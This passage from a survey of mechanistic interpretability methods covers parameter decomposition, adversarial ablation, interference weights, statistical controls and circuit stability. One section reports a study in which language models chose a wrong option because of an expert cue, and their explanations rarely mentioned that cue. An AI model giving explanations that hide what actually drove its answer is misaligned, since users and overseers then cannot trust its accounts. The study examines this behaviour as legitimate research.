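The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, so the ablation isn't conclusive. They also plotted how the output changed as they moved the hidden state through these two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed by ten along the other. In a comparison with ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, as one would expect of a variable the model uses.

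The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case of this problem. A parasite feature can also use two directions that are both active in ordinary text, as long as the model doesn't normally connect them. Checking whether a patch activates something unusual may therefore miss such a feature.

### Identification and equivalence classes

In statistics, a quantity is identified if the evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so they belong to one equivalence class until someone tests them with a magnet.

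Evidence can identify the answer to one question but not to another. Suppose two algorithms remain possible, and both predict that a certain patch will change "Paris" to "Berlin". Because they agree, the evidence identifies the effect of that patch, but it does not identify the algorithm. A different patch can distinguish the two algorithms if they predict different effects for it.

A high validation score rules out the hypotheses that would have scored badly, but doesn't show how many others would have scored just as well. All 159 mappings in the XOR network had perfect scores, so researchers couldn't use the score to choose between them. The best-fitting algorithm may also be a poor explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the pairs algorithm except for a mistake on one input. An algorithm that includes this mistake as an exception fits perfectly, but the simpler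 pairs algorithm may be more useful because it explains why the network's answer counts as an error.

Sutter and colleagues point out that even if a search finds only one match, that match might be a parasite feature. A convincing case for a mechanism therefore has to rule out rival explanations and pass tests that the search did not optimise for. Ablation was such a test for the proposed carry variable.

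### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose these gaps. In two audits, they looked for sections on assumptions and recorded whether papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. Of the ten hand-picked papers, five clearly did this and three partly did. The other two critiqued existing methods.

In the larger audit of 30 papers, the count was between 19 and 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. The coders agreed only moderately on this item (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26). Since they did not read the full papers, this audit is good evidence only that readers of abstracts seldom learn what a causal claim depends on.

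Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in the main text, with reasons to believe them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

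For the indirect-object circuit, they suggest three assumptions: the circuit contains every route to the answer, patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour. They criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the first. That is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and published the cases where it failed. But stating the assumption would have made it easier to see which claims those failures affected.

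Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become a formality. The fourth requirement is the best protection against this, since it calls for a test or a possible refutation. It would also be easy to apply to causal abstraction. Researchers could state which maps they permit, then report the interchange accuracy of the same maps on a network with random weights and on inputs with new content.

### When one good explanation is enough

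Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that uniqueness may not matter, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Similarly, physicists can usually calculate a planet's path with either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics without deciding which is correct, since the two describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

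Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability methods by their success on practical test tasks chosen to represent a larger goal. They object that success on the test supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

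The objection limits the pragmatic view but doesn't defeat it. The user needs to choose between the remaining explanations only if they disagree about something that matters for what the user intends to do or needs to know, and in that case their success so far is not enough. A pragmatist also has reason to reject the carry variable in Llama, because the explanation that includes it wrongly predicts what happens when someone removes it.

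How much has to be identified varies with the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest these minimum requirements:

| Purpose | What the evidence needs to identify |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | The representation, up to an invertible linear change and a shift |
| Steering a concept | The set of directions that carries the concept, but not each direction separately |
| Editing knowledge | Each individual element |

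They present these as starting points for research. The last one seems too strict for some edits, since Hase and colleagues could change single facts at almost every layer. Changing a fact without disturbing related ones may require much more.

An engineer who wants a smaller model for a fixed task can use any circuit that performs well on representative inputs. Someone who wants to steer a model's tone can use any direction that works reliably and has acceptable side effects, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In both cases the test resembles the intended use, and the user can notice when the method stops working.

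Claims about what a model will do in new circumstances need more evidence, since two algorithms that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on the next one. Claims that a model has lost an ability also need more evidence. Disabling one circuit sufficient for the ability proves little if the model has others, and successfully explaining that circuit doesn't show how many remain.

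## Splitting weights into parts and testing them by ablation

Most of the experiments so far test units that come from the network's design, such as attention heads and neurons. Training does not confine each computation to one such unit, so a computation can spread over several heads, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Networks can also fit more features into an activation vector than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

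*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a computation spread across attention heads. In one attention layer of a small language model, most heads direct some of their attention to recent tokens. Removing one small piece of the layer's query matrix sharply reduced this attention in every head that had much of it, while removing any other piece made no visible difference. Ablating one head at a time would have tested only part of this computation, together with whatever else that head does.

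They found the piece by parameter decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = u₁vᵀ₁ + u₂vᵀ₂ + … + Δ

Given an input x, each part computes the dot product of x with its direction v and adds that multiple of u to the output. Δ is the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of the parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. As with LoRA factors, many different sums give the same matrix, so the method adds a requirement that any given input should need only a few parts, and ablating the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged.

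### From gradients to worst-case ablations

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component has as many parameters as the network, so it can span several layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates and trains the sum to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. However, storing many network-sized components takes a lot of memory, the user has to guess k in advance, and gradients often predict the effect of an ablation poorly.

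Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one parts and replaced the gradients with ablations. They train small additional networks to predict each part's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. They then multiply the part by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training keeps the output close to the original under these masks, and a penalty on g pushes it towards 0 for as many parts as possible. The method worked on the same toy models and on two harder ones where the attribution-based method had done poorly.

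The 2026 study added adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the values of r that change the output most. Training then adjusts the parts and their predicted importance to reduce that change. The table shows how the three methods enforce each requirement.

| Requirement | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | Penalty on the squared difference | The same penalty | The same penalty, with Δ making the sum exact |
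| Each input needs few parts | The top k components must reproduce the output | Penalty on the sum of gᵖ | Penalty on the sum of gᵖ |
| Removing the others changes nothing | No separate loss | Output error under random masks, in all layers together and in one layer at a time | Output error under random masks and under worst-case masks |
| Each part is simple | Penalty on high rank and on spanning many layers | Rank one by design | Rank one by design, plus a penalty on parts that many inputs need |

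The penalty on frequently needed parts discourages a single part from serving two unrelated purposes. If g is always 0 or 1 and s tokens need a part, the penalty for that part is s × log₂(1 + s). One part needed by 8 tokens has a penalty of 25.4, while two parts each needed by 4 tokens have a total penalty of 18.6. The ordinary penalty on g is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't favor splitting the part.

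#### Why the choice of ablations matters

Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once is a weak test because their effects can cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3.

A decomposition could also pass this test without showing how the network finds its answers. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text, each producing the right output by itself, and mark only that part as important for its text. With all other parts off, this lookup table would reproduce the network's answers. Leaving some of the other parts on would reveal the problem, because they would interfere with the output.

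Random masks leave some parts on, but they rarely produce the worst combination. Suppose 100 parts are judged unimportant, but 50 of them each add 1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 1. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 3, because most of the changes cancel. An optimiser can keep every part that adds and remove every part that subtracts, which shifts the logit by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without adversarial masks, a search could find masks that made its output worse than random.

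The same example also shows that the test can be too strict. If the 100 parts belong to unrelated features in superposition, each may contribute only a little noise that normally cancels, and few people would say the network is using all of them. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make the optimiser apply the same masks to a whole batch of texts, so it can't fit them to the noise in any single text.

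### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were used. The average token needed 205 parts, about 2 per cent of those used.

The table shows how well the parts predict text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

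| What remains in the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12 per cent of its training, so the parts marked as important leave out much of what it learned later, even though the losses look close together.

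Under adversarial masks, the divergence from the original predictions grew as the optimiser searched for longer, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can severely disrupt the model's predictions. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people are likely to make. That is sensible for someone planning an edit, but the decomposition still has not met the requirement that every combination be harmless.

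#### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind this prediction. They found six when they only required the selected parts to predict "her" with everything else removed, and 150 when they also tested random and worst-case masks on the remaining parts.

| Treatment of the other parts | Probability of "her" with 6 parts | With 150 parts |
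|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst-case masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two readable pathways. Four detect in the first MLP block that "princess" is female and carry this information to the word "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing just one part of the gender pathway, in the last layer's attention output, changed the full model's top prediction to "his". The six parts also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

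This is good evidence that the pathways contribute to the answer, but they are not the whole mechanism. The six parts alone favour "her" more strongly than the intact model does, because they leave out computations that support other words. The larger circuit is more complete, but its prediction still weakens under worst-case masks. The researchers do not claim to understand all 150 parts.

In a second example, removing everything outside a circuit gave the wrong answer about whether parts of the circuit were necessary. After "< u , v", the full model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's attention output parts in layer 1 from the full model lowered this to 0.015. When everything outside the circuit had already been removed, the same ablation left the probability at about 1, as if layer 1 did not matter. When the outside parts were given worst-case masks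 instead, the ablation lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

### Editing the parts

If a part has the role that researchers assign to it, they should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction u with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

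The edit worked, with some side effects. A LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but text in general more, and one trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated parts. The edit also tests only half of their interpretation. It overwrote the part's original output direction, so its success shows that the part responds selectively to emoticons, but not what the part originally contributed to the prediction.

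In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran a stronger test. Their version decomposes only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in Δ. They applied it to a 12-block model that completes the common Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from predicting that line's completion and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

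The researchers then swapped and rescaled the output directions of two pairs of parts, but left the input directions unchanged. The model now completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while most other predictions barely changed. The swap reuses directions the model already had, so it tests what the parts output as well as when they respond. Training had not optimised for this swap, and the researchers tried only these two pairs. Short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and the researchers expect facts about the world to be harder.

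#### Poor localisation in larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got much worse results from adversarial decomposition than from their own method, which links each part to a feature in the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They tested one matrix in each of three language models.

To measure how precisely the parts could be edited, they first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose target features, removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on them, and divided the change in the targets by the change in other features. The table shows this score relative to the score from removing the same number of random parts, so 1 means no better than chance.

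| Method and target | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one feature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial, sets of features | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Their method, one feature | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Their method, sets of features | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |

The score somewhat favours their method because it measures features at the output of the edited matrix, which their method is trained to reproduce. Adversarial decomposition is instead trained on the model's final predictions, so a part could have a precise effect on behaviour and still change many intermediate features.

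That can't explain all of the difference. In another test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated one part and one of which activated a different part. For parts found by adversarial decomposition, it succeeded 20 per cent of the time in Gemma and 22 per cent in Qwen, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts in these models evidently had no recognisable theme. Poor settings may be partly responsible, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that the method usually needs careful tuning for each new model. But their results on a small model don't guarantee that the method will work on a larger one.

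Cao and colleagues left the ablation losses out of their method after finding that the losses had mixed or negative effects on scores. The method's precise edits are therefore not evidence that the unused parts can be removed in any combination.

### Redundant mechanisms

Even worst-case ablation can miss a backup. Suppose either of two parts, A and B, can produce the full output alone. If A has g = 1 and B has g = 0, the masks always leave A intact, so masking B by any amount doesn't change the output. Marking only A as important also incurs half the penalty of marking both. The decomposition then omits B, although deleting A alone would leave the behaviour intact.

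The ablation losses test whether the selected parts are sufficient however the masks weaken the others. The masks never weaken a part with g = 1, so the losses don't test whether the network needs each selected part.

Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their targeted version may be especially likely to lose redundant mechanisms, because Δ absorbs whatever the selected parts don't need. They consider the question far from settled and note that it is also unresolved for decompositions of whole models. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small show that such redundancy exists, but not how often a decomposition would miss it.

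### Do mechanisms add up?

All three methods assume that a network's mechanisms are vectors in parameter space, the space of all its possible weights, and that these vectors add up to its actual weights. In the attribution-based paper, Braun and colleagues argue that parameter space is a natural place to look for mechanisms because training builds up the weights there step by step, and a single vector can cover several heads and layers. They contend that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in one mechanism, then one vector implements it, however many neurons are involved.

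However, even when the parts sum to the network's original weights, their outputs may not sum to its original output. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1, outputs x. Its weights (1, 1) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but each of these vectors alone gives an output of 0, so it would be wrong to credit each with half of the behaviour.

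Δ can make any set of parts add up to the weights, so a correct sum is not evidence for a decomposition either. The testable claim is that the weights divide into parts and that each input needs only a few of them. In the 67-million-parameter model, this claim held approximately for random masks but failed under a long adversarial search.

Removing a part also involves a choice of baseline. Removing uvᵀ from a matrix sets that part's contribution to zero, which is a form of zero ablation, although Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with parameters avoids the need to choose a replacement activation. It can cause the same problem as zeroing a head with a large constant output. In the bracket example, removing one attention output part in the last layer destroyed the prediction, while removing the circuit's other output parts in that layer lowered the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498.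 The researchers think the first part mainly sets the usual size of the activations and has no sophisticated role in finding the bracket.

#### The network's own parts or a useful description

If a network has one correct set of parts, repeated decompositions should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method several times on the same model and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.52 for input directions and 0.48 for output directions. For whole parts it was 0.28, since two parts match only if both directions do. Untrained parts scored 0.01 on the same whole-part measure, so the runs had much in common but did not produce the same set of parts.

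They compared this with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate an MLP block. The similarity between transcoders was 0.81 when each learned to reproduce the output of its layer, but only 0.44 when they learned from the model's final predictions. Some of the disagreement between decompositions may therefore come from training on the final output, which constrains the intermediate steps less.

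The number of parts in use was more stable than their identity. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found consistent results for the numpy and pandas lines in the four-layer model, where 69 of the 77 parts from a joint decomposition closely matched parts from decompositions of the separate lines.

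Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suggest that it may have a range of equally faithful ones. The toy models show that the methods can recover known mechanisms, but for a language model there are no known mechanisms to check the results against. Researchers can establish only that removing or changing a particular part of a language model has a predictable effect.

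### Connections that help, harm or do nothing

Even when the parts are right, a large connection between two of them may serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They multiplied the transformer's matrices together to get virtual weights. Each virtual weight gives the direct effect of one unit, such as an input token, on another, such as the logit of an output token. They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder so that they could describe the block in terms of readable features.

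The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, but they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Training can't adjust them independently, so making one connection useful can make others large as a side effect. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections normally outweigh this one, and whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse.

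Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability p. Suppose one connection adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.4. On that prediction, the first has an effectiveness of about 0.0002 and the second about 0.03. The second connection is 150 times as effective, despite adding less to the logit, because its token is much more likely.

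Removing the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, while the middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful ones. A virtual weight's size was a much poorer guide than its effectiveness to whether it could be removed.

The model remained complex, however. In a random sample, 48 per cent of the virtual weights helped on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. Even the smaller set would contain more than twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. They suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser description, and expect similar interference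 between the parts that parameter decomposition finds.

These ablations also differ from removing a rank-one part, which edits an actual weight matrix. No edit to the original parameters removes only the connection from "IN" to "utions", because the vectors for those two tokens also determine thousands of other connections. Turner and colleagues could remove it by itself only in the expanded model, where every connection has its own weight.

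## Controls, sampling error and repeated training runs

When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model several times, they got partly different parts each time. Other causal results can also change when researchers repeat an experiment with different prompts, components or training runs. Each kind of repetition tests a different claim:

| What varies | Claim that the repetition tests |
|---|---|
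| Prompts | The effect holds for this class of prompts, not only for the ones in the sample. |
| Components | This component matters more than similar ones. |
| Training seed | The training procedure tends to produce this mechanism. |
| Training data | Something in the data causes the behaviour. |
| Starting checkpoint | The update has this effect among other weights too. |

The training seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. An engineer repairing one stored model needs to vary only the prompts and the components, not the seed.

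### Choosing the best of many components

Suppose a researcher ablates each of 400 heads on the same 100 prompts, and every head's true average effect is zero. If the measured effects vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, each head's average has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. If the errors are also independent across heads, the highest of the 400 averages will be about 0.3, or three standard errors above zero. That average would look convincing if the researcher had tested only that head, but the head's expected average on 100 new prompts is 0.

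Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. A head with a true effect of 0.2 has to score above the highest chance score among the other 399 heads, so it usually ranks first only when sampling error has raised its own score to 0.3 or more. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems that repeatedly pick the best of several rewritten prompts and found inflation about as large as expected from sampling noise.

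Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing a component on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on a separate set. The same applies to the choice of layer, replacement value or edit strength. Researchers who have to use the same prompts for both can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. With 400 heads and an error rate of 5 per cent, a head's score would have to exceed about 0.38 instead of 0.2.

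Held-out prompts from the same template protect only against sampling error. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that were necessary to a model and carried decodable information. Restoring these heads repaired the answer on the same prompt. These results did not imply that a head's computation would transfer cleanly to a different prompt.

### Confidence sequences

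Even researchers who test a single circuit often watch the results come in and stop when the score looks good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every prompt. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that all of these intervals contain the true average, so researchers can stop at any time and the interval will still be valid.

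For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version has this margin of error after n prompts:

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

With δ = 0.05, the values of δₙ for all n add up to 0.05, so the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most 0.05. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had committed to 2,000 prompts beforehand.

A tighter version uses an imaginary gambler. For each possible value m of the true average, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the scores will be above or below m:

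wealth = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × …

Y is the score on each prompt, and λ is the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose every prompt scores 0.97, and the gambler tests m = 0.90 with a constant bet of 0.5. Their wealth grows by 3.5 per cent per prompt and passes 20 after 88 prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 components, their wealth must reach 8,000, which takes about 260 prompts. Correcting for a large search can therefore require relatively few extra prompts when the scores vary little.

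Asiaee applied both versions to five circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 heads. Average normalised recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The betting method certified that all five circuits recover more than 0.90 after 102 to 118 prompts, and more than 0.95 after 357 to 1,545. This is strong evidence about average recovery on such prompts, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the circuits as the model's mechanism.

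The certificate also depends on the choice of intervention. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept half the units in one layer, swapping hidden values between images and checking whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. A larger sample would make either figure more precise, but it would not settle which swap rate is the right test.

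The method also needs scores with known limits, so Asiaee counts any recovery above 1 as 1 and any below 0 as 0. For example, this lowers the average of two recoveries of 1.4 and 0.6 from 1.0 to 0.8. Asiaee acknowledges that certification solves the estimation problem but not the identification problem.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Confidence sequences evaluate a circuit that someone has already found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. They used three language tasks in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. For each task they bootstrapped 100 datasets, drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, and repeated the search on each.

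The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, measured in the same way as Asiaee's overlap between sets of heads. Two circuits with ten edges each have about this overlap if they share seven edges.

Some of the instability arises because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. When the researchers calculated the effects of edges in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. An average over 100 such prompts would have a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean. But most searches use faster estimates based on gradients, and the standard deviation of these often exceeded the mean. A search also has to include or exclude each edge, so a small error near the cut-off can change the circuit.

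Changing the search settings could make more difference than changing the prompts. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one variant's circuit had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit. However, every circuit in that comparison gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so the result shows that the settings matter, but not how stable a good circuit would be.

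Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This test suits claims about particular edges, but claims about a circuit's effect can hold at much lower overlap. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared circuits from two samples of examples and found overlaps of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks. It then used each circuit to build vectors that change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. The vectors from the two samples were nearly the same (similarity 0.90 to 0.97), and so were their effects.

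*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a search method that guarantees a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. The method abstains on components for which it can't give this guarantee.

### Random networks as controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analyses tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, researchers obtained perfect interchange accuracy in untrained Pythia models.

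The paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network as well, then calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

One test used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Their success is therefore not evidence that training created a representation of sentiment. Activations can carry information about sentiment even without training, because the words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

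Researchers can also test a narrower claim by randomising only some of the weights. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the map coordinates of places. A probe applied after the text passed through randomised layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the randomised layers, which is evidence that the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what was in the word vectors.

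For claims about fine-tuning, the base model is usually a more informative control than a random network. If the same search finds an equally convincing mechanism in the base model, finding it in the fine-tuned model is no evidence that fine-tuning created it.

### Controls that match an edit in size

Random networks test a whole method, but to test one intervention, researchers need a negative control that disturbs the model about as much as the intervention does and lacks the relevant content. Matching only the number of edited parts, as with the random subsets in the CLIP study, may not be enough.

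A single random control can also be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first reported a score of 36 per cent after ablating a random set of heads in Pythia 1B, but eight further sets averaged 8 per cent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 control sets, each with 20 edges. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges in GPT-2 reduced faithfulness to 0.014, while ablating the most damaging control set left it at 0.758.

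#### The variable-specific standard

Random directions and components have not gone through the same fitting procedure, so they may lack more than the relevant content. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, developed a stricter standard while studying how language models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence in which an expert endorses a particular wrong option. The cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used it.

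The main experiment had four steps:

1. Fit a direction in the activations that tracks which option the cue names.
2. Erase the activation's component along this direction, or replace it with its value under a cue that names a different wrong option.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.
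4. Repeat the process with two control directions. For one, scramble the option labels and run the same fitting procedure. For the other, draw a random direction that matches the typical spread of the activations.

To pass, the cue direction had to have an effect distinguishable from zero, and each control had to produce less than half that effect, allowing for sampling error. Each control's effect also had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before analysing the test questions.

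| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | Measurable when replacing, but negligible; fails |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 | 0.0000 | Scrambled labels reproduce 61 to 76% of the erasing effect; fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.0006 | 0.0005 | Passes when replacing, but with larger edits than the controls |

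In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the cue direction accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in activations on held-out questions, and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction. Without the scrambled-label control, these results would have looked like good evidence that the explanation used the cue.

The pass in the smaller Llama model is less convincing. An edit's size depends on how much the activations vary along the direction, so giving all directions the same length does not make the edits equal. The scrambled direction's edits were typically 36 to 39 per cent as large as the cue direction's. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled direction that was just as effective per unit of edit size would reproduce under 40 per cent of the cue direction's effect and could therefore pass the test. Eftekharizadeh reports the imbalance and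 does not treat the pass as clean evidence that the cue was used.

The limit of ±0.1 is also too wide to be a strict test here, since it is more than 35 times the largest effect in the table. Despite the failures, the explanations may still depend on the cue through another route, because each edit changed only one direction at one token in one layer.

Results also need to replicate on new prompts. In the same model, erasing the cue direction had a positive effect of 0.0018 on an earlier set of questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was slightly negative and its interval included zero.

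The standard also applies to activation patching. In an earlier experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained the answer. Copying them moved the explanation score by 0.194 when both runs had the same cue, and by 0.189 when the copied activations came from a run with a different cue. Almost all of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named. An equivalent control for cross-model patching would use activations from a model with the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated data.

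Some interventions pass strict controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) changed models' behaviour by adding a direction calculated from contrasting examples. The average gain was 0.124, while controls with the same length, shuffled labels, or the same amount of disruption to unrelated prompts all had average gains close to zero. This is good evidence that the direction's content matters, although the model may also represent the behaviour in other ways.

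### Training data as the cause

Experiments on one fine-tuned model can only show what that run's weights do, however many prompts researchers use. To claim that something in the training data caused the behaviour, researchers also need control runs on altered data, like the training with generic phrases in the CLIP study, and several seeds for each dataset.

Suppose training on the data of interest raises a score by 10 points on average, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 8. The difference between one run on this data and one control run then has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11, which is larger than the effect. With eight runs on each dataset, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 4. Testing the original two models on more prompts would not reduce this variation, because it comes from differences between training runs.

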